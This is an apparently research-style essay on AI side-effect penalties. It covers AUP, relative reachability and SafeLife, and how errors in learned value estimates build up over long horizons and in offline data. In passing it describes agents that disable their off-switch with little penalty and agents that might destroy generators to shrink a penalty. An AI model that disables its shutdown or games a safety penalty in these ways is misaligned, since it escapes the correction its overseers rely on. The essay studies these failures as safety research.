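The off-switch and door examples involve no estimation error. The values 250 and 249 are exact under the paper's convention, and the rollouts in the door example are perfect. Turner and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the AUP penalty converges with probability 1 as the agent learns. In Correction, the agent still receives almost no penalty for disabling its off-switch after convergence.

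More training data or a larger network can't fix this kind of failure, because a learned Q-value can match the exact one and still give the wrong impact score. Accuracy tests alone therefore can't show that the score is right. The problem can also occur in larger worlds. The version of AUP that Turner and colleagues later scaled up to SafeLife uses neither a model nor rollouts, and the penalty that Overman and Bayati proposed in 2026 still compares each action with a baseline action at the same step. These methods can miss the same delayed effects unless their scoring functions anticipate what will happen if the agent keeps doing nothing.

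## How close have learned estimates come to exact ones?

In small test worlds, learned values have come close enough to exact ones to prevent most, but not all, side effects. The most direct evidence is from 2020, when Krakovna and colleagues penalized agents using the same impact score, computed with either exact values or values from a small neural network. Agents with exact values caused no side effects, while those with the network's values caused between an eighth and a third as many side effects as agents without a penalty.

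In the same year, Turner and colleagues used learned values in SafeLife, which is too large to compute exact ones. Their penalty removed between a quarter and nearly three quarters of the side effects, depending on the task. Both studies measured how the trained agents behaved but not the error in the values.

### The same score, exact and learned

Krakovna and colleagues used four levels to test for side effects. In the Vase level, a vase stands on the shortest path to the goal. The Box level is the room with the box and the corner. The other two are variants of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, with two or three boxes and the same number of coins. The agent has to collect all the coins, and it reaches them faster if it pushes boxes against walls, where they get stuck.

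The network, a universal value function approximator (UVFA), was very small. Each of its two halves had one hidden layer of 30 units and reduced its input to five numbers. The researchers chose this size after trying up to three layers, 200 units and 50 output numbers, so a larger network of the same kind would probably not have helped much.

The network learned by bootstrapping, using goals drawn from the agent's store of 100 past states. Whenever the agent met a state outside the store, that state had a 1% chance of replacing a random stored state.

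The table shows the average number of side effects per episode over the last 1,000 episodes of training, when the agents had stopped exploring.

| Level | No penalty | Exact values | Network | Network as a share of no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 12% |
| Box | 1 | 0 | 0.22 | 22% |
| Sokoban, two boxes | 2 | 0 | 0.53 | 27% |
| Sokoban, three boxes | 3 | out of memory | 1.04 | 35% |

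Krakovna and colleagues also tested a reward for keeping the starting state reachable. It worked in the Vase level but prevented no side effects in the other three levels, because their tasks can't be done without some irreversible change. This reward did worse than a rough estimate of a better measure.

The average of 0.12 probably reflects a few agents that broke the vase every time, rather than every agent breaking it occasionally. The researchers trained 50 agents with the network, and 0.12 is 6 out of 50. If 6 agents always broke the vase and 44 never did, the standard error would be 0.046, and the paper gives a margin of 0.05. The Box result fits 11 agents out of 50 in the same way. So the network probably worked as well as exact values in most training runs and failed completely in some.

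An inaccurate estimate can weaken a bad incentive as well as a good one, and in the sushi restaurant, errors in the estimate partly hid a flaw in the score. Without a baseline, the score rewards the agent for taking the dish off the belt. Agents with exact values interfered once per episode, while agents with the network interfered 0.64 times. With a baseline, the figures were 0 and 0.05.

The two versions also differed in their discount factor, which was γ = 0.99 for the exact agents and 0.95 for the network agents. A two-step detour reduces an agent's task reward by 2% at 0.99 and by almost 10% at 0.95, so the network agents had more to gain from a damaging shortcut. They also gave less weight to distant goals. A goal 20 steps away keeps 82% of its value at 0.99 but only 36% at 0.95.

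Krakovna and colleagues also tuned β, the weight on future tasks, differently for exact and network agents. They chose the highest β at which an exact agent still earned its full task reward, or a network agent earned at least 90% of it. The looser rule allows a stronger bonus, which would tend to reduce side effects. In the two-box puzzle, exact agents trained for a million episodes and network agents for 100,000. Both trained for 50,000 in the Vase and Box levels, so those levels give the fairer comparison, though some of the gap may still come from the discount factor.

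One reviewer of Krakovna and colleagues' paper asked whether the extra reward adds variance and makes training harder. This is plausible, since the agent uses that reward while still learning it, and it would be consistent with some runs failing outright. The same reviewer doubted that future tasks could cover every side effect. In a museum, for example, a robot would need a task for each statue.

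That objection is weaker than it looks, because each future task is to reach one complete state of the world. If the robot breaks a statue, it can no longer reach any goal state in which that statue is whole. The network is more likely to be the problem, because it would have to represent one statue among hundreds while using only a few numbers to describe the whole museum. Another reviewer noted that results on such simple gridworlds don't show whether the method works in more complex ones.

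### SafeLife

SafeLife is much more complex. It follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many living neighbours it has. An agent walks around the grid and can create or destroy cells next to it. The levels contain fragile green patterns that don't affect the agent's reward. The agent can disturb moving patterns just by walking past, because the cells around it neither die nor come to life.

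With billions of states, Turner and colleagues could not assign a random reward to every state, as they had done in their gridworlds, because the Q-values would have taken far too much experience to learn. They trained the agent in three stages instead:

1. **An encoder.** The agent took 100,000 random steps and recorded what it saw. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them, learned to reduce each game screen to a single number. That number became the auxiliary reward, and nobody chose what it should represent.
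2. **A Q-network.** For the next million steps, a second network learned how well the agent could maximise that number. The researchers then froze it.
3. **The task.** For the last 3.9 million steps, the agent trained on its task reward minus the AUP penalty, calculated from the frozen network's Q-values. The researchers raised λ slowly from 0.001 to 0.1, since an agent that faces a large penalty too early learns to stand still.

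The discount factor was 0.97, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 5% of its full weight. The comparison agent trained without a penalty for the same total of five million steps. Both agents used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A run with AUP took about eight hours on a graphics processor, compared with six without it.

In the three "append" tasks, the agent builds grey cells on marked tiles, and in the "prune" task it removes red ones. The levels are static except in append-spawn, where generators keep producing random yellow cells. For each task, Turner and colleagues made four sets of eight levels and trained 18 agents in total. They also tested a simple penalty on every cell that differs from its starting state. This penalty needs no value function.

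| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to no penalty | AUP's task reward, relative to no penalty | Simple penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | higher | similar side effects, less reward |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | similar | far fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-still (more green cells) | 63% | lower | fewer side effects, less reward |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

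The figures for append-still come from six million steps, because all agents needed longer to learn that task.

In the static levels, the simple penalty prevented side effects about as well as AUP's learned values did, or better. It had an advantage there because, when nothing moves by itself, the number of changed cells is almost the same as the side effect being measured. But AUP left the agent freer to do its task.

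The learned values mattered most in append-spawn, where the simple penalty failed. According to the documentation for the official benchmark, Partnership on AI's *SafeLife*, constantly changing patterns can swamp such a penalty with noise, and an agent may even destroy the generators to reduce it.

Turner and colleagues also tried an auxiliary reward that took less computation, a random weighted sum of the pixels in a shrunken game screen. It roughly matched the unpenalised agent in the prune task, did slightly worse than the encoder in append-still, and had little effect in append-still-easy. The paper gives conflicting results for append-spawn. In one sentence, the random sum is among the methods that did "extremely poorly", while in another it matched the encoder on reward and cut side effects by 48%. The second is probably right, since the paper's discussion repeats it. Turner's thesis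 reprints both sentences.

### What the side-effect scores measure

These percentages describe damage to green cells. At the end of an episode, Turner and colleagues compared the green cells with those in a copy of the level that had run for the same number of steps without the agent. The score is the amount of rearranging needed to make the two sets of cells match. A perfect score is 0, and disturbing one pattern adds about 4. They therefore judged the learned values against a rollout, which is easy to run in a simulated game.

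*Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) describes a longer version of the score, which runs both copies for another 1,000 steps and compares how often each cell is green. This version can detect damage that unfolds after the agent has left, which a comparison at the end of the episode would miss.

AUP could reduce side effects even if its Q-values were inaccurate. It never penalises doing nothing, but if the network's estimates were pure noise, every other action would still carry some penalty, so the agent would do less and break less. The append-still results partly fit this explanation. The AUP agent earned less reward than the unpenalised one, and its episodes lasted about 780 steps on average instead of 472. But in append-spawn it earned 11% more reward in two thirds of the time, which random penalties on acting would be unlikely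 to produce.

Large errors in the Q-values could also be harmless, because the penalty uses only the difference between two Q-values in the same state, and an error that raises both by the same amount cancels out. Errors that don't cancel matter more because the differences are small. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a value at γ = 0.97 can be as high as 33, while a move that the agent can undo in one step should change that value by at most 1. An error of 3% in one of the two values could be as large as the whole penalty for that move.

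Another limit is that Turner and colleagues tested the agents on their training levels. The encoder and the Q-network had also learned from those levels, so the main results don't show how good the estimates would be on other levels. In a harder test from Partnership on AI, agents see each training level only once and then play 100 fixed levels ten times each.

The results also varied a good deal between runs. Turner and colleagues note large differences between sets of levels, and a reviewer of their paper pointed out that several of the main learning curves overlap. In a separate series of runs on append-still-easy, the same default settings left "just over half" of the side effects, compared with 27.8% in the main experiment. That series used three sets of levels instead of four and averaged over the last 100 episodes. The benefit in this task is therefore much less certain than the 27.8%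 figure suggests.

### Changing the settings

Those separate runs were part of a sweep in which Turner and colleagues varied one or two settings at a time on append-still-easy. They first tried 8, 16, 32 and unlimited training levels, where unlimited meant a new level for every episode. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but for each number, even the worst AUP setting did better than the unpenalised agent.

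The runs with unlimited levels are the best evidence that the estimates work beyond a few familiar levels. In these runs, AUP with an encoder that produced 16 numbers substantially reduced side effects without losing reward. These runs used a single task and levels from a single generator, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar kinds of situation. With an encoder that produced only one number, AUP earned less reward as the number of levels grew, and Turner and colleagues suspect that one number can't describe so many levels.

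For most numbers of levels, however, larger encoders led to more side effects. Turner and colleagues report that the auxiliary rewards from larger encoders were harder to learn, which presumably made the Q-values worse. If so, this is the closest the study comes to showing the harm a poor estimate does. But a reviewer of the paper objected that the encoder's size and the quality of the Q-values changed together, so their effects can't be separated. Training Q-networks for different lengths of time on the same auxiliary reward would have avoided this problem.

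The penalty's strength mattered too. At a final λ of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving altogether.

### Why one auxiliary reward was enough

Turner and colleagues hypothesize that optimal values are strongly correlated across reward functions, which would explain why a single auxiliary reward worked so well. For example, a robot that breaks its own wheels gets worse at nearly every errand, so testing it on one errand is enough to reveal the damage. Turner and colleagues add that the correlation might also explain why a universal value function approximator (UVFA) can learn values for many goals in one network.

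If the hypothesis holds, almost any reward should work, but the random pixel sum did well in only one task out of four. The Q-values learned for it may have been worse. It may also have had a weaker penalty, since the paper lists its λ as 0.001 throughout, while λ for the encoder version rose to 0.1. The two rewards are on different scales, though, so these λ values aren't directly comparable.

The hypothesis also applies only to damage that interferes with many goals. In an Alignment Forum discussion of Turner and colleagues' results, a commenter worried that an encoder would overlook small but important changes, such as the death of one person in a crowded world. Turner expected distance to be a bigger problem, because a robot's impact on something a mile away might not change any of its auxiliary values. He also said he had no theorem linking these deep learning results to the preservation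 of options in general.

Adding more auxiliary rewards reduced side effects in the gridworlds. In SafeLife, however, four or eight rewards did worse than one, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. Correlation between the rewards could explain why extra ones didn't help, but not why they made the results worse.

The sweep's design may be part of the answer. According to the paper, every setting not being varied stayed at its default, and the default encoder produced one number. All the auxiliary rewards in this part of the sweep would then have been that number or multiples of it. The extra networks would have learned the same goal again, so the sweep could not show whether a more varied set of goals helps.

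In a student project at Oregon State University, Saxena and Crowley trained agents to cross SafeLife levels without disturbing green cells. One network learned the task and all the auxiliary values together, and a second network with fixed random weights supplied the auxiliary rewards. Their undated slides, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Navigation Environments*, report that the lowest side-effect score fell as auxiliary rewards were added, from 2.86 with one to 2.81 with two and 2 with four or eight. The lowest score was 3 for ordinary AUP and 5.17 for an agent without a penalty.

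These are the best scores, not averages, so they are weak evidence, but they make it less likely that extra rewards are harmful in themselves. Saxena and Crowley also tried to predict the penalty directly, without auxiliary Q-values. With that method, most episodes ran out of time before the agent reached the goal.

### Fewer side effects from better learning?

The AUP agents' task rewards suggest another explanation. In append-still-easy, the AUP agent had overtaken the unpenalised agent in task reward by step 2.8 million, although it had spent its first 1.1 million steps on the encoder and the Q-network. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty might work as reward shaping, meaning extra reward that helps an agent learn its task faster. This would be odd, because shaping normally requires some knowledge of the task, and the auxiliary reward contained none.

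If the penalty did speed up learning, some of the drop in side effects may have come from the agent's greater skill rather than an accurate estimate of impact. Burden and colleagues give some reason to think so. They trained agents without an impact penalty on a wide range of append-still levels and tested each on 13,000 episodes. PPO agents caused the most damage in episodes where they earned a middling reward, and very little where they earned the maximum. Longer episodes also tended to have more side effects.

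Training these PPO agents for ten million steps instead of five cut their average side-effect score by about a quarter, from 0.32 to 0.24. That is as large as AUP's improvement in the prune task, though the levels and the scoring differed. Training for 30 million steps brought no further improvement, and the scores varied widely between episodes. In append-spawn, the AUP agent's shorter episodes gave it less time to do damage, but its side effects per step were also lower, at about 58% of the unpenalised agent's.

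### No replications since 2020

No published replication of either study, or larger test of learned auxiliary Q-values, has turned up as of December 2026. One of the most favorable reviewers of Turner and colleagues' work considered it a proof of concept that AUP can scale, not a thorough evaluation. In *Auxiliary Utility Preservation*, the programmer udeepam adapted the method to Procgen, a collection of video games with randomly generated levels, but published only the code. In 2026, Overman and Bayati tested a penalty like AUP's on coding tasks and text adventures, but used ratings from language models instead of learned Q-values.

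Both studies are old by the standards of machine learning, and their networks were tiny compared with today's. Larger networks might estimate these values far better, but there is no published evidence on whether they do. Researchers could test this directly in the two-box puzzle, which is small enough to calculate the true penalty for every action. They could then compare those penalties with a network's estimates and see which errors change what the agent does.

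## Over how long a horizon are learned values accurate?

In published tests, agents have used learned values to choose actions over as many as 5,000 steps, nearly always in simulations where each action has only one possible outcome. 5,000 steps take 100 seconds for a robot that acts 50 times a second, and almost 14 years for an agent that makes one decision a day.

Discounting limits the horizon by giving distant effects little weight. Error also limits it, because small errors add up along the chain of estimates that connects the present to a distant effect. Raising the discount factor γ gives distant effects more weight, but it also lengthens the chain and lets more error build up.

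### How far a discount factor reaches

The usual measure of an agent's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), the sum of the discount weights 1 + γ + γ² and so on. An effect that many steps away still has about 37% of its full weight. The effective horizon was about 33 steps in SafeLife (γ = 0.97) and 250 steps in Turner and colleagues' gridworlds (0.996). In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments with future tasks, it was 100 steps for the exact values (0.99) and 20 for the network (0.95).

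Those horizons suited short episodes in small environments. But if an agent makes one decision a day, its impact score would have to cover 3,650 steps to include an effect ten years away.

| γ | Effective horizon | Weight after one year | Weight after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 33 days | 0.0015% | 5 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 2.6% | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 0.996 | 250 days | 23% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
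| 0.99981 | about 5,300 days | 93% | 50% |

At γ = 0.996, the effect has a weight of about 4 in 10 million, so even a very large effect would barely change the score. The same is true of a permanent effect. If an auxiliary reward pays 1 every day and stops for good in year ten, the agent's value falls by only about 4 parts in 10 million, because the days after year ten contribute only that share of the total.

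To give the effect half its full weight, the designer needs γ³⁶⁵⁰ = 1/2, which means a γ of about 0.99981.

The designer could also make each step longer. If a step stands for a month, an effect ten years away is only 120 steps away, and at γ = 0.996 it keeps 62% of its weight. But the agent still acts every day, so the learner has to estimate what a month of good decisions would achieve.

### How errors add up

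To see how far bootstrapping can spread an error, suppose that training leaves every estimate within ε of its own target:

$$\left|\hat V(s) - \left(R(s) + \gamma \hat V(s')\right)\right| \le \varepsilon$$

The true values satisfy the same equation with no error at all. Subtracting one from the other shows that the error at s is at most ε plus γ times the error at s′. If E is the largest error in any state, then E ≤ ε + γE, and therefore

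$$E \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The bound also holds for optimal values, which include a maximum over actions, because the error in the estimated maximum can't be larger than the largest error among the estimates for individual actions.

Errors can therefore grow to ε times the effective horizon, which is 250ε at γ = 0.996 and about 5,300ε at the γ = 0.99981 needed for the ten-year effect. Without discounting, the error has no fixed cap. *Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (2026) bounds it by Dε, where D is the number of bootstraps in the chain.

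How much this matters depends on what the values measure. In relative reachability, every value lies between 0 and 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at γ = 0.99981 unless ε is below about 0.0002. At γ = 0.996, ε only needs to be below 0.004. If the agent can receive an auxiliary reward at every step, the largest possible value also grows with 1/(1 − γ), so the error stays the same fraction of that value. The value lost when the agent permanently loses the reward grows too, but the value lost when it misses the reward at a single step doesn't, and the error can be much larger than that loss.

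For the ten-year effect, raising γ is clearly worthwhile, because the effect's weight increases about a millionfold while the error bound increases by a factor of 21. But raising γ can make closer effects harder to distinguish from error. An effect a week away already has 97% of its full weight at γ = 0.996, so it gains almost nothing, while the error could be 21 times as large.

The bound describes the worst case, in which every error has the same sign. Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) show in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* that the error in a value is exactly the sum of the per-step errors further along the path, each discounted by its distance. If those errors are random and unrelated, many cancel, and the total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. In the daily example, the typical error would then be about 11 times the per-step error at γ = 0.996 and 51 times at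 γ = 0.99981.

Systematic errors don't cancel. For instance, if every reward is negative and the network's estimates are all slightly too close to zero, each step adds an error of the same sign, and the total can grow in proportion to the horizon.

An impact penalty subtracts one action's Q-value from another's, so any error the two values share still cancels. This probably helps most with small, reversible actions, because the best plans after either action soon pass through the same states. After an action with lasting effects, the two plans may never reach the same states, so the errors are less likely to match.

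A high γ also slows learning. Each full round of updates is guaranteed only to reduce the error to γ times its previous size, so halving the initial error can take 173 rounds at γ = 0.996 and 3,650 rounds at γ = 0.99981. This fits the drop in performance that Turner and colleagues saw in their crate gridworld as γ approached 1.

### A small training error and a large value error

A learner's training error measures how far its estimates are from their targets, which themselves contain estimates. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated combination lock to compare this error with how far the estimates are from the true values.

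The lock has between 256 and 4,096 states in a line. In each state, one of two actions moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of -1 for every step until it reaches the end. There is no discounting, so the true value of a state is minus the number of steps left, and the researchers could check every estimate against it.

One experiment compared two versions of a deep Q-network (DQN). The one-step version bootstrapped after every step. The 64-step version added up 64 recorded rewards before it used an estimate, so its chain of bootstraps was 64 times shorter. The data covered all the states and actions evenly, so gaps in the data can't explain any difference between the two versions.

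The two versions had similar training errors, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true values. Its value errors increased with distance from the end of the lock, and its performance fell faster as the lock got longer. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target updates made little or no difference.

In a similar test, Xu and colleagues found that the one-step version's value error grew about a thousandfold when the lock's length increased from 512 to 4,096 states. The lock was only eight times longer, so the per-step errors almost certainly grew too. A calculation that holds ε fixed as the horizon increases may therefore be too optimistic.

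### More data and larger networks

Park and colleagues also tested whether more data or larger networks would solve the problem. They used four simulated robot tasks: moving a humanoid through a giant maze, rearranging eight cubes with a robot arm, and solving two button puzzles with the arm. Their datasets ranged from a million to a billion steps, up to 1,000 times the usual size. To isolate the effect of long horizons, they gave the agents exact positions instead of camera images and removed goals that were unlike the data.

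None of the four standard methods the researchers tried solved all the tasks, even with a billion steps, and all four failed completely on the eight cubes. Versions of the tasks with fewer objects were solvable with data from the same source. For one method, the researchers also trained networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, which took eight days. This helped somewhat on some tasks, but performance often levelled off or fell. They acknowledge that a still larger network with other settings might do better.

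Using multi-step targets with the original network helped much more. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) reports success rates for these four tasks and an easier one with four cubes. The table also includes DCRL, Jeon and Lee's own method, and SHARSA, a method by Park and colleagues that picks an intermediate goal and then the actions to reach it.

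| Task | One-step | Multi-step | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant humanoid maze | 3% | 78% | 42% | 93% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 5 | 19% | 92% | 90% | 100% |
| Button puzzle, 4 × 6 | 13% | 53% | 55% | 87% |
| Four cubes | 20% | 21% | 74% | 37% |
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 15% | 5% |
| Average | 11% | 49% | 55% | 64% |

The length of the chain can't explain every failure. Episodes last at most 1,500 steps in the eight-cube task and 4,000 in the giant maze, yet the eight-cube task is much harder for every method in the table.

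In the ten-year example, 64-step targets would cut the worst-case multiplier from about 5,300 to 83, although each 64-step estimate may have a larger error. They also introduce a different kind of error, because each target includes any mistakes in the recorded behaviour. It therefore estimates the value of following that behaviour for 64 steps and acting well only after that. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) adds that fixed multi-step targets can obscure important short-range decisions.

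This is a particular problem for impact measures because they depend on optimal values. For example, a target that followed 64 of the random actions from the AUP gridworlds would badly underestimate what the agent could achieve.

### Extending only the good targets

Xu and colleagues addressed this problem in November 2026 with Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning (HQL), which decides at each recorded step whether to extend the target. It samples a few alternative actions like those in the data and compares their estimated values with the recorded action's. If the recorded action's estimated value is at least as high as the best alternative's, the target continues through it. Otherwise the target stops there and uses an estimate for the rest.

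The researchers first tested HQL on the combination lock, after replacing some of the recorded actions with wrong ones. The 64-step learner's error rose sharply once the data contained any wrong actions. One-step learning handled the wrong actions but still accumulated error as the lock got longer. HQL had a lower error than either at every length.

After a million updates on recorded data, HQL succeeded 40% of the time on six sets of simulated robot tasks with episodes of 500 to 4,000 steps. After another million steps of practice, its success rate was 74%, compared with 49% for the best learner with ordinary one-step or multi-step targets.

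Of HQL's logged targets, 77% covered one step, 17% covered two, and none covered more than six. HQL therefore shortened the chain only slightly, and most of the benefit seems to have come from choosing the right steps to skip. That choice depends on the learner's own values, so a learner that ranks actions wrongly will extend the wrong targets.

The researchers' longest test used eight robot manipulation tasks with episodes of 1,000 to 5,000 steps and γ = 0.9999. That discount factor gives an effective horizon of 10,000 steps, more than the ten-year example requires. A version of HQL succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 53% for 100-step targets and 46% for 200-step targets, though they trained each method only once. The robot chose 25 actions at a time, so an episode of 5,000 steps involved only 200 decisions.

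### Splitting the path in half

DCRL, which Jeon and Lee published in September 2026, shortens the chain much more. It relies on the fact that a path's length is the sum of the lengths of its two halves. In discounted values, the lengths become exponents and the sum becomes a product:

$$V(s,g) = V(s,w) \times V(w,g)$$

where w is the midpoint of a recorded path from s to g. At γ = 0.9, for example, a goal four steps away is worth 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66.

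The method repeatedly halves a recorded path until only single steps remain. The value of a single step is γ, so the learner doesn't need to estimate it. Training then proceeds from the shortest pieces to the longest. A path of 3,650 steps takes 12 rounds of combining, whereas one-step learning needs a chain of 3,649 bootstraps. Recorded paths may contain detours, so a second part of the training uses multi-step targets to find shorter routes by joining pieces of different paths.

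Fewer rounds don't improve the worst case. Jeon and Lee's bound grows as fast as the one for multi-step learning, because the path still has the same number of pieces and each can contribute an error. The advantage they found was practical and depended on the order of training. When they reversed the order in the giant humanoid maze, the success rate fell from 93% to 18%.

They also measured the error directly, in combination locks with up to 2,048 states. For states at least half the lock apart, ordinary 64-step learning had an average error of 9.1 steps in estimating the distance in the longest lock. DCRL's error was 1.8 steps in the 1,024-state lock and about the same in longer locks. Without the ordering, its error also rose to 9.1 steps.

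An error of nine steps is less than 1% of a distance of 1,024 or more, but it would be far too large for judging an ordinary move, which may change the distance to a goal by only one step. It should be easier to detect when a goal becomes impossible to reach, because its distance becomes infinite. Every pair of states in this test had a path between them, though, so the result doesn't show whether the network would detect that a path had disappeared.

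DCRL also assumes a deterministic world, and the product rule generally fails when outcomes are random. Suppose a faulty robot turns left or right at random, and both corridors lead to its charger. Ignoring discounting, it has a 1/2 chance of going through the left corridor and is certain to reach the charger from there, so the product rule gives 1/2. The true value is 1, because the robot reaches the charger whichever way it turns.

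### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

The product rule fails in this example, but a weaker rule still holds: the value of reaching a goal is at least the value of reaching it through any particular intermediate state. In terms of distance, this is the triangle inequality:

$$d(s,g) \le d(s,w) + d(w,g)$$

A quasimetric is a distance that obeys this rule but can differ between the two directions. Travel distances in a world often differ in this way. For example, an agent can push a box into a corner in a few steps but may be unable to get it out again.

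In *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability*, Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026) explain how an earlier method, Quasimetric RL (QRL), uses this rule instead of a chain of bootstraps. The network's design guarantees the triangle inequality. Training makes all distances as large as possible while keeping the distance across each recorded step at 1 or less. Two states ten recorded steps apart therefore have a distance of at most 10. With enough data, the distances grow until they match the lengths of the shortest paths.

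In theory this gives exact values, at least in a deterministic world. But QRL almost never succeeded in the giant humanoid maze, where later methods did much better. The table shows their success rates after training on either long runs through the maze or short pieces of a route.

| Method | Long runs | Short pieces |
|---|---|---|
| QRL (2023) | 1% | 0% |
| TMD (2025) | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| MQE (November 2025) | 46.5% | 26.5% |
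| ReQRL (October 2026) | 86% | 79% |

*Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces TMD, a method designed for worlds with chance events, and proves that it converges to the optimal distances when the data fully cover states and actions. In a maze with random teleporters, TMD trained on short pieces of a route reached 29% success, compared with 9% for QRL. But a simpler method without a quasimetric reached 44%.

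*Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) introduced MQE, which combines the triangle inequality with targets of varying length. Both short and long targets mattered. When trained on short pieces in the giant humanoid maze, MQE succeeded 0% of the time with one-step targets alone and 1.7% of the time when every target covered 50 steps. The paper's proof is weaker than the one for TMD because it guarantees only that the agent does at least as well as the behaviour in its data, not that it finds the best route.

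They also tested MQE on a real robot arm, whose training data showed it moving only one object at a time. The arm succeeded in 10 of 15 attempts at moving two objects in a row, 4 of 15 with three, and 2 of 15 with four. None of the three other methods ever succeeded with four.

ReQRL, by Yamada and colleagues, limits how quickly the distance can change along movements the robot could make over several steps, and takes the maze's walls into account. It also sends the robot through intermediate waypoints. Another quasimetric method with waypoints reached 80% and 66% in the same maze, so much of the improvement over QRL may come from the waypoints.

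ReQRL's distances depend only on coordinates that the designers choose in advance as relevant to the goal. This is reasonable in a maze, but an impact measure has to reflect changes in things that its designers didn't think to list. For example, if the coordinates left out a vase, breaking it would not change the distances.

### The longest tests

| Test | Longest horizon | Random outcomes | What the researchers measured |
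|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock, Park and colleagues and Xu and colleagues | 4,096 states | no | value error and, in the first study, performance |
| Combination lock, Jeon and Lee | 2,048 states | no | error in distance |
| Giant and larger mazes | 4,000 steps | no | success |
| Robot manipulation, Xu and colleagues | 5,000 steps | none reported | success |
| Teleporter mazes, Myers and colleagues | 1,000 steps | yes | success |

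Only the combination locks check the values directly. Success rates are weaker evidence, because a robot can reach its goal as long as its estimates rank the best action first, even if the values are very inaccurate. Errors that don't affect the robot's route could still make an impact penalty much too large or too small.

Several of these results also depend on very large datasets. A simulator can produce a billion steps fairly quickly, but a single agent that makes one decision a day would need about 2.7 million years.

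## What happens in situations unlike the training data?

A value network can be badly wrong about states and actions that were rare in its training data, and its errors tend to be overestimates. These can hide damage in an impact score, because if the network overestimates what the robot can still do with a wedged box, the penalty for wedging it is too small. A network that was accurate when training ended can also become wrong later, because it returns the same value for the same input even after the world or the people in it have changed.

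### How an overestimate spreads

This problem is easiest to study in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and can't try anything new. A similar problem arises with impact measures even when the agent keeps acting, because their auxiliary Q-values are for goals the agent isn't pursuing, and its experience may contain few of the actions those goals require.

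*Deep Reinforcement Learning* traces the error to the Q-learning target, which includes the highest estimated value among the actions available in the next state. Some of those actions may never occur in the data for that state. If the network overestimates one of them enough to give it the highest value, the target includes the overestimate, and bootstrapping passes it back to the preceding state, which may be common in the training data.

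In the box example, pushing the box into the corner has a true Q-value of 0 for the goal of getting it under the window, while the no-op has 0.590. Suppose the data include the wedged box but not every move the robot could make beside it. One of the missing moves would bring the box closer to the window on open floor, so the network also gives it a value of 0.60 in the corner. The target for pushing the box into the corner then becomes 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54. The difference from the no-op shrinks from 0.590 to 0.05, so most of the penalty disappears.

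The highest estimate tends to be too high even when the errors average zero. If five actions are each worth 0.50 and their estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.10, the highest estimate averages about 0.62.

*Regularized Behavior Value Estimation* (2021) describes how an overestimate can keep growing. Neural networks are smooth, so raising the value of one action also raises the values of similar ones. These may include the unseen action whose value was used to set the target, so the target then rises further. An agent that can still act would try the overrated action and learn its real value, but an offline learner never gets that correction.

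### From 2018 to 2026

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, measured this extrapolation error on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained agents on three kinds of recorded data: a million varied steps from an agent with very noisy actions, a million steps from an expert, and the experience of another agent that was learning at the same time.

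In all three cases, the agent that only learned from the data did much worse than the one that collected them, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. The result is most striking for simultaneous training, where both agents used the same algorithm and identical data. They differed only in that one chose the actions, and the other did worse in every trial. When trained on the expert's data, the agent soon preferred actions the expert had never taken.

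Fujimoto and colleagues also prove that Q-learning with a table of values converges to the optimal values of a different world, in which outcomes are as frequent as in the data and an untried action keeps its initial value in the table. To address this, they restricted the agent to actions resembling those in the data, which removes the error entirely in finite, deterministic worlds. An impact measure with this restriction would treat a broken vase as irreparable if nobody in the data had repaired one.

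*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) attributes much of the error to the way common networks extrapolate. Outside the training data, their output continues roughly in a straight line, so values that rise towards the edge of the data keep rising beyond it. The researchers trained value networks on four robot datasets and looked for the actions with the highest estimated values. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible action, the recorded actions averaged 0.62 to 0.84, while the highest-valued ones averaged 0.95 to 0.99.

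Their method lowers the estimated values of actions outside the data, and it did well on standard benchmarks. This helps an agent choose familiar actions but doesn't show what unfamiliar ones are worth. In February 2026, *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* still treated overestimation as a difficult problem for offline learning.

### When the world changes but the input doesn't

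In the cases so far, the environment stays the same, but the agent reaches parts of it that the data don't cover. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a change in how the environment responds to actions. Another kind of change comes from other agents, whose behaviour can alter the results of the robot's actions even if the physics stays the same.

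| What is different | Example in the box room | What a frozen network returns |
|---|---|---|
| States | A second box appears, which the network never saw in training | An extrapolated value |
| Dynamics | The floor has become sticky, so a push no longer moves the box | The old value |
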